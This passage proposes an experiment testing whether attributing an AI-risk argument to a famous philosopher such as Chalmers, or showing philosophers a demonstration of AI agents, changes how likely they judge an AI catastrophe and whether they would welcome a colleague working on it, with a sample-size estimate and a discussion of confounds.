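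Only an experiment could isolate the effect of a famous name. Researchers could send philosophers the same short argument for taking the risk seriously, telling half that Chalmers wrote it and the other half that a doctoral student did. Half of each group, chosen at random, would also see a demonstration of what current AI agents can do. To avoid deceiving participants, Chalmers and a student could write the argument together and agree that either name might appear first. Participants would then say how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was and whether they would want a colleague to work on the risk. The second question matters because a famous name might make the topic more respectable without making a catastrophe seem more likely.

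If 30 per cent of one half would welcome such a colleague and 40 per cent of the other half would, the experiment would need about 350 people in each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The 2009 survey of philosophers had more people than that. Running the same experiment on AI researchers, with Bostrom and Hinton as the names, would show whether AI researchers still discount an argument when it comes from a philosopher.

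The results would describe the present, though. Almost every philosopher has now heard that AI might kill us all, and most have used a chatbot, so the name and the demonstration would both be less new than they were in 2010 and 2022. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by using a danger that philosophers haven't yet discussed. That would measure how much a famous name helps get an unfamiliar worry considered, which is closer to the situation Chalmers was in.
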